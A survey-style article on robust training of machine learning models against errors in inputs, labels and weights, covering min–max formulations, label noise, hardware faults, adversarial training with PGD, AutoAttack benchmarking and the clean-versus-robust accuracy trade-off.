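# Robust Training under Input, Label and Model Uncertainty

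## Where uncertainty enters training: inputs, labels and the model

Robust training is a family of machine learning methods for building models that keep working despite errors in their inputs, in the labels they learned from, or in the models themselves. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, trace it to operations research on planning for uncertain quantities, which started in the 1950s, and to the statistician Peter Huber, who in the 1960s began the formal study of estimates that hold up when the data contain outliers or the assumptions are inaccurate. Since the 2010s, the best-known branch has dealt with small, deliberate changes to inputs that make neural networks fail.

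### Learning from labelled examples

The setting is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with answers. Take a classifier for brain scans. Each training example is a pair: an input $x$, here the brightness of every pixel in the scan, and a label $y$, the diagnosis on file. The model $f_w$ is a formula with adjustable numbers $w$, its weights, of which there may be millions. Given a scan, it returns a predicted diagnosis. A loss function $\ell$ turns the gap between prediction and label into a number, close to zero for a good prediction and large for a bad one. Training is a search for the weights with the lowest average loss over the $n$ examples:

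$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the weights with the lowest average loss on past patients. This average stands in for the loss on future patients, which the hospital cares about but cannot compute. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, list several reasons the substitution can fail. There may be too few examples, the examples may contain noise or annotation errors, and conditions in use may differ from those in training. The formula does not account for any of these problems. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, point out that it takes the training data exactly as they are. It also assumes that the weights used in the clinic will be the ones found in training.

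### Three places for an error

Input uncertainty means that the features a model receives, in training or in use, may differ from the true or expected ones. For example, a scan may be blurred because the patient moved during the examination.

Label uncertainty means that the answers attached to training examples may be wrong, ambiguous or tampered with. For example, a sharp scan may be labelled meningioma when the tumour was a glioma. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, list medical errors, missing entries, misconfigured laboratory equipment and physicians who interpret the same variable differently among the causes of outliers in medical data. Some of these corrupt the inputs and others the labels.

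Finally, suppose the scans and diagnoses contain no errors, but a rural clinic wants to run the classifier on a small, cheap device, so engineers store each weight with fewer digits. The device then runs a slightly different model from the trained one, which is one form of model uncertainty. In *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings*, Kanneti and Shah (2026) cut each weight of a brain tumour classifier from 32 bits to 16. The classifier had about three million weights, and its accuracy on 573 validation images went from 82.20% to 82.37%, a difference of one image. Rounding to 16 bits is mild, though. According to *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), lower precision can weaken fine detail that a diagnosis may depend on and make a model more sensitive to data that differ from those used to calibrate the rounding. A rounded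 model may therefore cope worse with a blurred scan than the original would.

Sorting errors by location is a convenience, and other authors classify them differently. Wang and colleagues separate model mismatch, numerical errors and data inaccuracies. In their scheme, the rounded weights are a numerical error, while the blurred scan and the wrong diagnosis are both data inaccuracies. Hanselle and colleagues treat inputs, labels and the sample of examples as separate places for uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out an older, more philosophical distinction, based on whether more information would reduce the uncertainty. A coin toss stays unpredictable however much one learns about the coin, so its uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who does not know whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail has epistemic uncertainty,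 which a dictionary can resolve. Either kind can arise at any of the three locations. Location matters more for designing a training method, because it determines which changes the method has to withstand.

### Several meanings of "model uncertainty"

Inputs and labels are fairly clear terms. "Model uncertainty" is not, and authors use it for at least three different problems.

One is altered weights, as on the clinic's device, which runs $w+v$ instead of the trained weights $w$, where $v$ is a small error. Such errors can come from rounding, faulty memory or imprecise analog circuits.

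Model uncertainty also arises because many settings of the weights may fit the data about equally well, leaving no basis in the data for choosing among them. For the idealised case without noise, Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the version space, the set of all models in a class that make no mistakes on the training data. If these models disagree about a new patient's diagnosis, the data do not settle it. Real data are noisy, so researchers use a looser set, the Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models in the class whose error on the test data is within a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ of the error of a reference model with satisfactory accuracy.

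In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical image classifiers, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design. The 50 copies differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main comparison, a statistical test at the 95% level could separate only two models from the best of their group. Yet the copies disagreed on many individual images, from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The models counted as equally valid partly because the test has less power when there are few images. Measured accuracy within one ultrasound group varied by up to 16%. But a hospital with the same few images could not have told the models apart either, so a patient's result could still depend on the random starting values.

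A model class may also be unable to represent the true relationship between inputs and labels, which statisticians call misspecification. A linear classifier that gives each pixel a fixed weight cannot represent "a bright ring anywhere in the picture", however good the data is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reserve the term "model uncertainty" for this case and use "approximation uncertainty" for not knowing which member of the class is best. Other papers may use "model uncertainty" differently.

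Robust training is hard to apply to model misspecification because the changes to guard against must be specified. If the true decision boundary is nonlinear, a linear classifier can't represent it, however much its weights are changed. Robust training would have to consider other model classes, an analysis that Hüllermeier and Waegeman judge infeasible in practice. According to *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022), most practitioners ignore misspecification, which could be acceptable if the model class is large enough.

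Deep neural networks are often so flexible that some setting of the weights comes close to almost any true relationship. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, accept this but argue that a related error remains, because limited data and the penalties that keep training stable push all the trained networks away from the truth in the same direction. The range of the networks' predictions can therefore be narrow and still exclude the right answer. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks on artificial data from a known curve. Where the curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise, the networks made similar wrong predictions, and their noise estimates included the error. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every copy of a network misclassified in the same way.

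Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, take a trained classifier and measure how far its probabilities can shift before an individual prediction changes. One version of their measure reaches beyond the model class, because it allows shifts that break the classifier's simplifying assumption that features are independent within each class. This is only a partial solution, since the measure shows how much error a prediction could absorb but not how much error there is. It also assesses a finished model and does not train a better one.

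### The min–max formula

Most robust training methods replace the average loss with a worst case. Write $u$ for the unknown error, $U$ for the uncertainty set, meaning the collection of changes that training must withstand, and $L(w,u)$ for the average training loss when the error is $u$. The problem becomes

$$\min_w \; \max_{u \in U} \; L(w,u)$$

For each candidate $w$, the inner maximum finds the change in $U$ that produces the highest loss. The outer minimum then picks the weights for which this worst-case loss is smallest. If the real error lies in $U$, the loss under it cannot exceed the worst-case loss for those weights. The guarantee does not cover errors outside $U$.

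| Source | What $u$ is | What $U$ contains | Loss on example $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | a change $\delta_i$ to each input | all changes with size $\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon$ | $\ell(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i)$ |
| Labels (two classes) | a mark $s_i$ for each label: 1 if flipped, 0 if not | all markings with at most $\Gamma$ flips | $\ell(f_w(x_i),\, (1-2s_i)\,y_i)$ |
| Altered weights | a change $v$ to the weights | all changes with size $\lVert v\rVert \le \rho$ | $\ell(f_{w+v}(x_i),\, y_i)$ |

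The sets for inputs and labels come from work by Bertsimas and colleagues, as reported by Chen and Paschalidis, that uses both in a single classifier. In the label row, $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so the factor $(1-2s_i)$ reverses its sign when $s_i = 1$. Rival models fit the scheme less neatly. For them, $U$ is the set of models consistent with the data, and one can either choose a prediction or decision that holds up across all of them or report the range of answers they give.

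Wang and colleagues write the formula for any uncertain factor. They point out that the set would ideally be centred on the true value, such as the scan without the blur, but nobody has that value. Practitioners centre the set on the recorded value instead. This works because distance is symmetric, so if the recorded scan is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the true one is also within $\epsilon$ of the recorded scan.

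The size of the set is a judgement. A set that is too small may miss the real error, while one that is too large reduces performance in ordinary conditions to protect against events that never happen. Solving the inner problem is also difficult. For neural networks, the usual approach is adversarial training, which searches for a new harmful input change at each step, commonly with projected gradient attacks. The unknown $u$ can also be a whole shifted population of patients, as in distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

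### Errors before training and errors in use

A blurred scan can do harm during training, if it is in the data the model learns from, or after deployment, if it comes from a new patient. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, argue that these two cases call for opposite attitudes.

With an error in use, the weights come first and the error second. Whoever trains the model has no chance to respond, and in the hostile case an attacker can study the finished model before choosing the input. Planning for the worst makes sense, hence min–max. With an error in the archive, the damage is already done when training begins, and the trainer has the last move. A natural response is to look for a plausible correction of the data under which some model fits well:

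$$\min_w \; \min_{u \in U} \; L(w,u)$$

*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) draws the same line between DRO and robust statistics by the moment at which the contamination occurs.

According to *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024), worst-case training tends to emphasise large losses, while best-case training tends to suppress them. If the model confidently classifies a scan labelled meningioma as a glioma, the worst-case formula gives that scan more weight, and the best-case formula gives it less because the label is probably wrong. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that best-case formulas reproduce many of the classical estimators of robust statistics. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* objects that this resemblance is the main argument in their favour. A best-case formula does not guard against anything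 by construction, so its protective effect has to be inferred from its similarity to procedures already known to work. A rare tumour that the model has not yet learned also produces a large loss, so best-case training may discount it too.

Average-case treatment lies between the two. It assigns probabilities to the possible errors and minimises the expected loss. Adding random noise to the inputs during training is a familiar example. Anderson and colleagues describe average-case treatment as generally less conservative than planning for the worst. However, someone has to supply the probabilities.

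The timing of an error only partly determines how to treat it. Labels matter only during training, since a new patient arrives without one, so label errors belong with the best-case methods under Blanchet and colleagues' argument. But the classifier of Bertsimas and colleagues guards against the worst set of label flips, which is sensible for anyone who suspects tampering and cannot tell which labels to correct. Altered weights are a simpler case because rounding and hardware faults occur after training.

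### One example, three errors

A model with two inputs and two weights is enough to show how differently the sources behave. Let $w=(2,-1)$, and take a single example $x=(1,\,0.5)$ with label $y=+1$, which might stand for "tumour", with $-1$ for "no tumour". The model predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. Multiplying that score by the label gives the margin:

$$m = y\,(w\cdot x) = 2\cdot 1 + (-1)\cdot 0.5 = 1.5$$

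A positive margin $m$ means the prediction is correct, and a larger margin means it is more decisive. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is $\max(0,\,1-m)$. It is zero once the margin reaches 1, as it does here, and otherwise equals the shortfall.

*Changed inputs.* Let each coordinate of $x$ move by up to 0.2. The most damaging move lowers the first coordinate, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. The input becomes $(0.8,\,0.7)$, and the margin falls by 0.6 to $1.6-0.7=0.9$. This drop is 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights, $2+1$. The loss rises to 0.1.

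*Changed weights.* If each weight can instead move by up to 0.2, the worst weights are $(1.8,\,-1.2)$ and the margin is $1.8-0.6=1.2$. This time the margin falls by 0.3, which is 0.2 times the sum of the absolute inputs, $1+0.5$. The loss stays at 0.

*Flipped label.* With $y=-1$ the margin is $-1.5$ and the loss 2.5.

For inputs and weights the pattern holds for any linear model. When each coordinate may move by up to $\epsilon$, or each weight by up to $\rho$, the worst-case losses are

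$$\max\Big(0,\;1-m+\epsilon\sum_j |w_j|\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\Big(0,\;1-m+\rho\sum_j |x_j|\Big)$$

Robustness to input changes therefore acts as a penalty on large weights, and not only with the hinge loss. For linear regression, Chen and Paschalidis report Xu and colleagues' result that guarding against a bounded disturbance of each feature is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the absolute value of that feature's coefficient. In the average case, Hanselle and colleagues show that Gaussian noise on the inputs of a least-squares model adds a penalty on the squared coefficients. Such penalties were in use long before anyone interpreted them as protection against bad inputs.

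Training for robustness to weight changes penalizes the size of whatever the weights multiply. In this small model that is $x$, which training cannot alter. In a deep network, the weights of each later layer multiply the outputs of the layer before it, called activations, which training can make smaller. The two kinds of robustness can even conflict. Doubling the weights to $(4,-2)$ doubles the margin to 3. It also doubles the cut in the margin from input changes, so a change of 0.5 per coordinate still brings the margin to zero. The cut from weight changes stays at 0.3, and the tolerable error per weight rises from 1 to 2. Larger weights are therefore safer if the hardware adds errors of a fixed size. This advantage disappears if the errors grow in proportion to the weights, as they roughly do when a device rounds to a fixed number of significant digits.

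Errors in the inputs and weights together can cause more loss than the sum of their separate losses. When the inputs and weights can each move by 0.2, the worst margin is $1.8\cdot 0.8-1.2\cdot 0.7=0.6$ and the loss is 0.4. The loss is 0.1 when only the inputs move and 0 when only the weights move. The reductions in the margin add up in this example, but the weight error causes no loss on its own because the original margin is large enough to absorb it.

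An input can be slightly blurred and a weight slightly off, but in a two-class problem a label is either right or reversed, so a flip makes the loss jump. The label set therefore limits the number of flips, while the other sets limit a distance. The choice between worst, average and best case also matters more for labels. If this label has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 0.25, compared with 2.5 in the worst case and 0 in the best. For the input change, the average loss over the four extreme moves is 0.025, compared with 0.1 in the worst case and 0 in the best.

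The jump in loss is also largest for correctly classified examples with the largest margins. Flipping the label of a correctly classified example produces a loss of 2.5 if its margin is 1.5, and a loss of 6 if its margin is 5. For fixed weights, the worst $\Gamma$ flips therefore fall on the examples with the largest margins. Real filing errors happen before training and cannot be chosen according to the model's margins, so when mistakes are accidental, the min–max rule for labels protects against an adversary that does not exist.

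## How much research each source has received

Changed inputs have received the most research, followed by wrong labels. There is much less research on withstanding altered weights. This ranking comes from lists and databases that different people built for different purposes, so it does not support exact ratios. It also applies only to totals, and changes when random errors are counted separately from worst-case errors, the kind an opponent would choose.

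### Counting the papers

The best-known tally of papers covers adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept the list, which he described as unfiltered. It had more than 1,000 papers, according to a page last updated in November 2019 (Carlini, 2018). It had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a continuation. By 1 September 2026, Waseda had added 2,806 papers, or about 240 a month.

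A classifier picks the papers for the continuation. It learned from Carlini's entries which words indicate a paper on adversarial examples, and it scores new arXiv preprints from 0 to 100%. In a test on papers it was not trained on, it ranked a listed paper above an unlisted one 99.8% of the time. But the continuation keeps every paper that scores at least 40%, including some that the classifier rates as more likely not to belong. The August 2026 entries include backdoor attacks, jailbreaks of language models, a label-flipping attack, a study of fault tolerance in pruned networks and a paper on protecting websites from malicious database commands. The count for research on inputs therefore includes some research on labels and weights.

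The *adversarial machine learning* page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) gives a broader figure. It lists 8,984 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author in China and gives their share of the world total as 27%, which implies about 33,000 articles in all. "Adversarial machine learning" usually also covers tampering with training data and stealing models, so this total again includes more than research on changed inputs.

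The largest figure for label noise comes from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, which lists 23,319 works under the topic *Learning with Noisy Labels in Machine Learning*. OpenAlex created its topics by grouping works that often cite each other, and it uses a model to predict each work's topic from its text. The figure is undated, and it is too high for label noise alone because the topic also includes automated machine learning and methods for tuning the settings of a training procedure, which have little to do with wrong labels.

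A hand-picked reading list gives a far smaller number, 278 resources including surveys and code, according to Context Awesome's *awesome-learning-with-label-noise*. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome-Learning-with-Label-Noise* reproduces the list, which starts with a paper from 2008 and was last updated in May 2024. The field is still big enough for reviews of single applications. For example, *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024) covers only diagnosis and prognosis, and leaves out outlining organs or tumours in images.

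The most careful count of research on altered weights is in *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a systematic review of hardware faults later extended to March 2024. The reviewers' database search for work since January 2019 returned 2,165 results, many of them about using machine learning to diagnose faults in other equipment, such as power lines. After discarding these and following up references, the reviewers read 242 papers, judged 220 eligible and analysed 76 that made a new technical contribution.

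Even the 76 papers are an imperfect measure of research on training for altered weights. They include some that only measure the damage from faults and others on faults in a network's intermediate results. But the review left out work that deals only with weights in memory protected by error-correcting codes, and methods tied to particular designs such as vision transformers.

There is no similar tally for research on worst-case weight changes, although that literature is clearly substantial. Its central method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network against the worst weights near its current ones. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (2026) and *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) together name a dozen variants.

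The ETO and OpenAlex totals are the most comparable because both are meant to be broad. They show more papers on inputs, roughly 33,000 to 23,000, and the ETO figure covers only six years. Removing unrelated papers from both totals could widen or narrow the gap. Carlini's 13,697 entries are not comparable with the 278 label-noise resources or the 76 hardware papers, because Carlini tried to list everything, while the other two counts include only the work people thought most useful.

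### Random errors and worst cases

Most research on label errors deals with accidental ones. The titles on the label-noise reading list concern estimating each annotator's reliability, correcting the loss for known error rates, or giving less weight to suspicious examples, and few mention an attacker. In February 2025, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach wrote in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* that the direct use of adversarial training against label poisoning "remains largely unexplored". They believed their method, FLORAL, was the first to use adversarial training specifically for this purpose.

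That claim seems to apply only to adversarial training in the strict sense, where the attacker picks new label flips as the model changes. Bal and colleagues themselves cite attacks on the labels of support vector machines from 2012 onwards, and defences that filter out suspect examples, reweight them or correct the classifier. In 2020, Chen and Paschalidis described a classifier by Bertsimas and colleagues that already guarded against the worst set of label flips.

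Research on weights, by contrast, pays plenty of attention to worst-case changes, but usually to improve generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. The aim is to find a flat minimum, a setting of the weights around which the loss stays low, because many researchers believe that such settings generalise well. The variants of SAM follow from this aim. Some reduce the computation needed for training, others make training more stable, and one is for data in which some classes have few examples.

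A flat minimum should also help a network tolerate changes to its weights, but researchers have treated this as a side interest. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues wrote in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (February 2026) that "few works" had considered random noise in a model's weights. They had to qualify this, because several papers on analog chips train networks to tolerate device noise, and researchers have added random changes to weights during training since at least 1996 to improve generalisation. The 76 hardware papers also show that engineers have studied faulty networks for years. Jacobson and colleagues object that the work on analog chips is tied to particular applications or relies on changes to the hardware. They describe a gap in general methods and in theory about which kind of training best prepares a network for noise.

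*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robustness research examines whether any change within a small distance of an input causes an error. A user may care more about how often random changes within that distance cause errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues knew of only four studies, from 2021 to 2025, that set out to train models to reduce this frequency.

The count of four studies is low because it includes only methods explicitly designed to raise the chance that a prediction survives a random change. Adding noise to training inputs is a much older practice, and Jacobson and colleagues cite six papers from 2020 to 2023 on random input corruption. Random input changes do seem neglected compared with adversarial ones, but less so than the count suggests. The neglect may also matter less than it seems. When Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods across 229 models,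 adversarial training usually protected against random changes better than the methods built for them, though with some loss of clean accuracy.

The amount of research on errors in training inputs is harder to estimate, because none of the counts separates them from input errors that occur when a model is in use. Deliberate tampering is actively studied, and the Waseda list includes many papers on poisoning and backdoors but hardly any on accidental damage, such as a blurred scan in a hospital's archive. Statisticians have worked on flawed data since Huber's papers in the 1960s, so any neglect is specific to research on deep networks.

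Research on worst-case training has probably focused most on inputs, then weights, then labels. For random errors, labels have received the most research, and it is unclear whether inputs or weights come second. These rankings are based on authors' descriptions and paper titles, because nobody has counted the papers on worst-case and random errors separately.

### Why the imbalance exists

Part of the explanation is that gradients take little computation. A gradient shows how to change each number so that the loss rises fastest. In a neural network, the calculation that training already uses for the weights can also provide a gradient for every pixel of the input. An attacker can then change all the pixels slightly at once and repeat the step a few times.

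This is not possible with labels, which can only flip outright. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 labels to flip out of 1,000. For a fixed model the search is easy, since the worst flips are those with the largest margins. But Bal and colleagues point out that such flips are easy to spot, and that support vector machines with a soft margin, which tolerate some misclassified examples, already cope well with outliers. The flips that do real harm shift the decision boundary once the model has trained on them, and the most harmful set of these is hard to find because there are so many combinations.

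This gives a credible reason for the shortage of worst-case work on labels, and it comes from researchers who had to deal with the difficulty. It does not explain the shortage of work on robustness to altered weights. Gradients for weights take no more computation than gradients for inputs, since ordinary training computes them at every step. SAM needs only one extra step in the direction that raises the loss. If computation were the deciding factor, training for faulty weights would be as common as training for altered images.

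Reliable hardware is a better explanation there. Jacobson and colleagues write that high-fidelity digital hardware has "minimized this issue", and that interest is growing because analog chips, which use less energy, introduce errors that engineers cannot fully remove. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* leaves out faults in error-corrected memory, which fits this explanation because such memory repairs many errors before they reach the model. Neither work tests whether reliable hardware kept researchers away, but the explanation would be wrong if analog chips became common and research on these errors did not increase.

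A shared benchmark may have helped to keep attention on inputs. RobustBench, which *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) dates to 2021, is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers with a fixed set of attacks, giving researchers a common score to improve. In earlier tests of more than 50 defended models with those attacks, all but one were less robust than reported, often by more than ten percentage points. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that the few training studies on random input changes used different measures, so nobody could tell which method was best. They also state that every earlier robustness benchmark dealt only with worst-case inputs.

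However, RobustBench cannot have started the imbalance, because Carlini's list had passed 1,000 papers by November 2019, before the benchmark existed. RobustBench may be as much a result of the field's size as a cause of it, and the evidence so far does not distinguish between these explanations.

The most intuitive explanation for the attention given to input attacks is that they are easy to see. Anyone can tell that something is wrong when a model gives two nearly identical pictures different labels, whereas a flipped label looks like any other label and a changed weight is one number among millions. This may well have drawn people to the subject, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Label noise also became a large field without such demonstrations, perhaps because wrong labels are a routine problem for people who collect data.

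Some of the imbalance may be reasonable. Most wrong labels are accidents, which worst-case training suits poorly, so label researchers may prefer statistical methods more because of the problem itself than because of any oversight. This does not justify the gap for labels that strangers supply over the internet, where tampering is a realistic threat.

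## Changed inputs: adversarial training of image classifiers

Researchers have tested adversarial training most thoroughly on image classifiers. Most published results use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. ImageNet is larger and has 1,000 classes.

### Searching for the worst image

A computer stores a picture as a list of brightness values, each from 0 to 255. The usual rules allow an attacker to change every value by at most 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, these limits are 8/255 (about 0.031) and 4/255. The permitted pictures form a norm ball around the original, with distance measured by the largest change in any single value, known as the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For a picture with only two values, the ball is a square centred on the original. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so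 its ball has $2^{3072}$ corners, far too many to check one by one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the ball by repeating one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_w(x^{t}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the same amount $\alpha$. If a pixel has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back to the limit. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself.

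The two-weight classifier from the first section can illustrate a step. Its input is two pixels with brightness $x=(1,\,0.5)$, its weights are $w=(2,-1)$, and the label $y=+1$ gives a margin of $m=1.5$. The hinge loss is zero for any margin above 1, so its gradient can't guide the search here. The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, always has a nonzero slope. At $x$ the loss is 0.201 and its gradient with respect to the pixels is $(-0.36,\,0.18)$, so the first pixel should get darker and the second brighter to increase the loss. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.15$, one step gives $(0.85,\,0.65)$ and raises the loss to 0.300. A second step would reach $(0.70,\,0.80)$, which is outside the square, so the projection returns it to $(0.8,\,0.7)$. The loss there is 0.341, the highest in the square.

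The trainer then updates the weights as in ordinary training, but on the attacked picture $x'$ instead of the original:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w\, \ell(f_w(x'),\, y)$$

With a step size of $\eta=1$, the weights become $(2.23,\,-0.80)$, and the smallest margin in the square rises from 0.9 to 1.23. An ordinary update on the original picture would give $(2.18,\,-0.91)$ and a smallest margin of 1.11. Adversarial training repeats both stages for every batch of pictures because the worst picture changes with the weights.

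In this linear example, one jump of the full 0.2 would have found the same corner, since the gradient's signs never change. This shortcut is called the fast gradient sign method. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, and the shortcut can fail badly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that networks trained on large one-step changes learned to handle those particular pictures but had no resistance to PGD.

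But PGD might also miss the worst picture. To check, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The searches ended at many different places, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, though an isolated worse picture could still exist. The justification for the weight update has a similar gap. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst picture is the right one for reducing the worst-case loss, but the theorem's conditions do not hold exactly for their networks. The worst-case loss still fell steadily in practice.

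### From 46% to 75% robust accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' paper, presented at a conference in 2018, set the pattern for later work. On CIFAR-10, their network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training with seven PGD steps. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of the test images correctly. Network size mattered a great deal. Small networks could learn the task from ordinary images, but when trained against the strong attack they predicted the same class for every image.

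Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed where PGD fails. Some defences make PGD fail without making the network any safer. If a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient may be rounded to zero, leaving PGD with no direction in which to change the image, as with the hinge loss above.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses this by combining four attacks in a test called AutoAttack. The first two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One uses the standard loss for classifiers, and the other uses a loss that stays the same if all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth tries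 random changes and needs no gradients. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. One defended CIFAR-10 model scored 89.48% against the first attack and 0% against the second. Its developers had reported 31.4%. Mądry and colleagues' model did much better, at 44.04%.

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack for its rankings. Its organisers also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model, in case new defences overfit to AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still described AutoAttack as the standard tool.

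The top entries on the leaderboard come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), with a robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, 44.78% on its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet. *MeanSparse* starts from networks that have already gone through adversarial training and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in their internal features. This has little effect on ordinary pictures but removes much of what an attack relies on. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better models may exist that nobody has submitted.

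More computing power alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Training against a ten-step attack requires about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the previous CIFAR-10 record of about 74% with 300 million computer-generated training images. They predicted from many smaller training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

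They also showed attacked pictures to people in a small study and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. A network could therefore score 100% only by giving some answers that people consider wrong. Adversarial training can create the same kind of label error, because it keeps the original label for every attacked picture.

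### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy the same network would have reached with ordinary training. Bunzel collected this figure for nearly all of the 186 models on RobustBench.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to each value | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Number of robust models | 98 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.49% | 73.12% |
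| Mean robust accuracy | 53.44% | 46.69% |
| Mean difference in clean accuracy from ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture | −7.59 points | −8.52 points |
| Most robust model: clean accuracy | 93.6% | 78.80% |
| Most robust model: robust accuracy | 75.28% | 62.12% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the attacker may make larger changes on CIFAR-10. For many CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel used the ordinary accuracy of a similar architecture because nobody had published one for the exact architecture. The 41 CIFAR-10 models with exact matches show a slightly larger loss in ordinary accuracy, 7.92 points. On CIFAR-100, the loss is 13.96 points for exact matches and 17.47 for all models.

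These figures may understate how much accuracy is lost through robust training. The ordinary ImageNet models were trained with an older recipe, although a better one was available, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models used additional training data. On the other hand, the averages include early models, and newer ones do better. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. The best robust models are more relevant to someone choosing a model today, but even these fall short of the best ordinary models, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet.

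A method called TRADES lets the trainer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced it by dividing a model's errors under attack into two groups. Natural errors are pictures that the model gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary errors are pictures that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. TRADES has a separate term for each group:

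$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(x_i)\,\Vert\,p_w(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, $p_w$ is the network's predicted class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an attack can shift them, with zero meaning no shift. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to stable predictions relative to correct ones.

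In the two-pixel example, the attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.82 to 0.71, a divergence of 0.030, so the total loss is $0.201+0.030\beta$. The attack contributes about an eighth of the total at $\beta=1$ and over two fifths at $\beta=5$, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues used.

The second term does not contain the label, so it also applies to unlabeled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) adds such images to the training data and labels them with the predictions of an ordinarily trained model.

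There is no agreed way to decide which balance of clean and robust accuracy is best. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with nine from the previous five years by averaging the two. That treats a point of one as worth a point of the other, which makes sense only if attacks are common. Bunzel declined to combine the two numbers, arguing that any single score hides information. Clean accuracy probably matters far more than robust accuracy for a hospital whose scans come from its own machines, but the operator of a content filter faces people who are trying to get past it.

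### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting, in which further training keeps improving performance on the training images but lowers robust accuracy on the test images. The network learns to resist attacks on images it has seen many times, but this resistance does not generalize to new ones.

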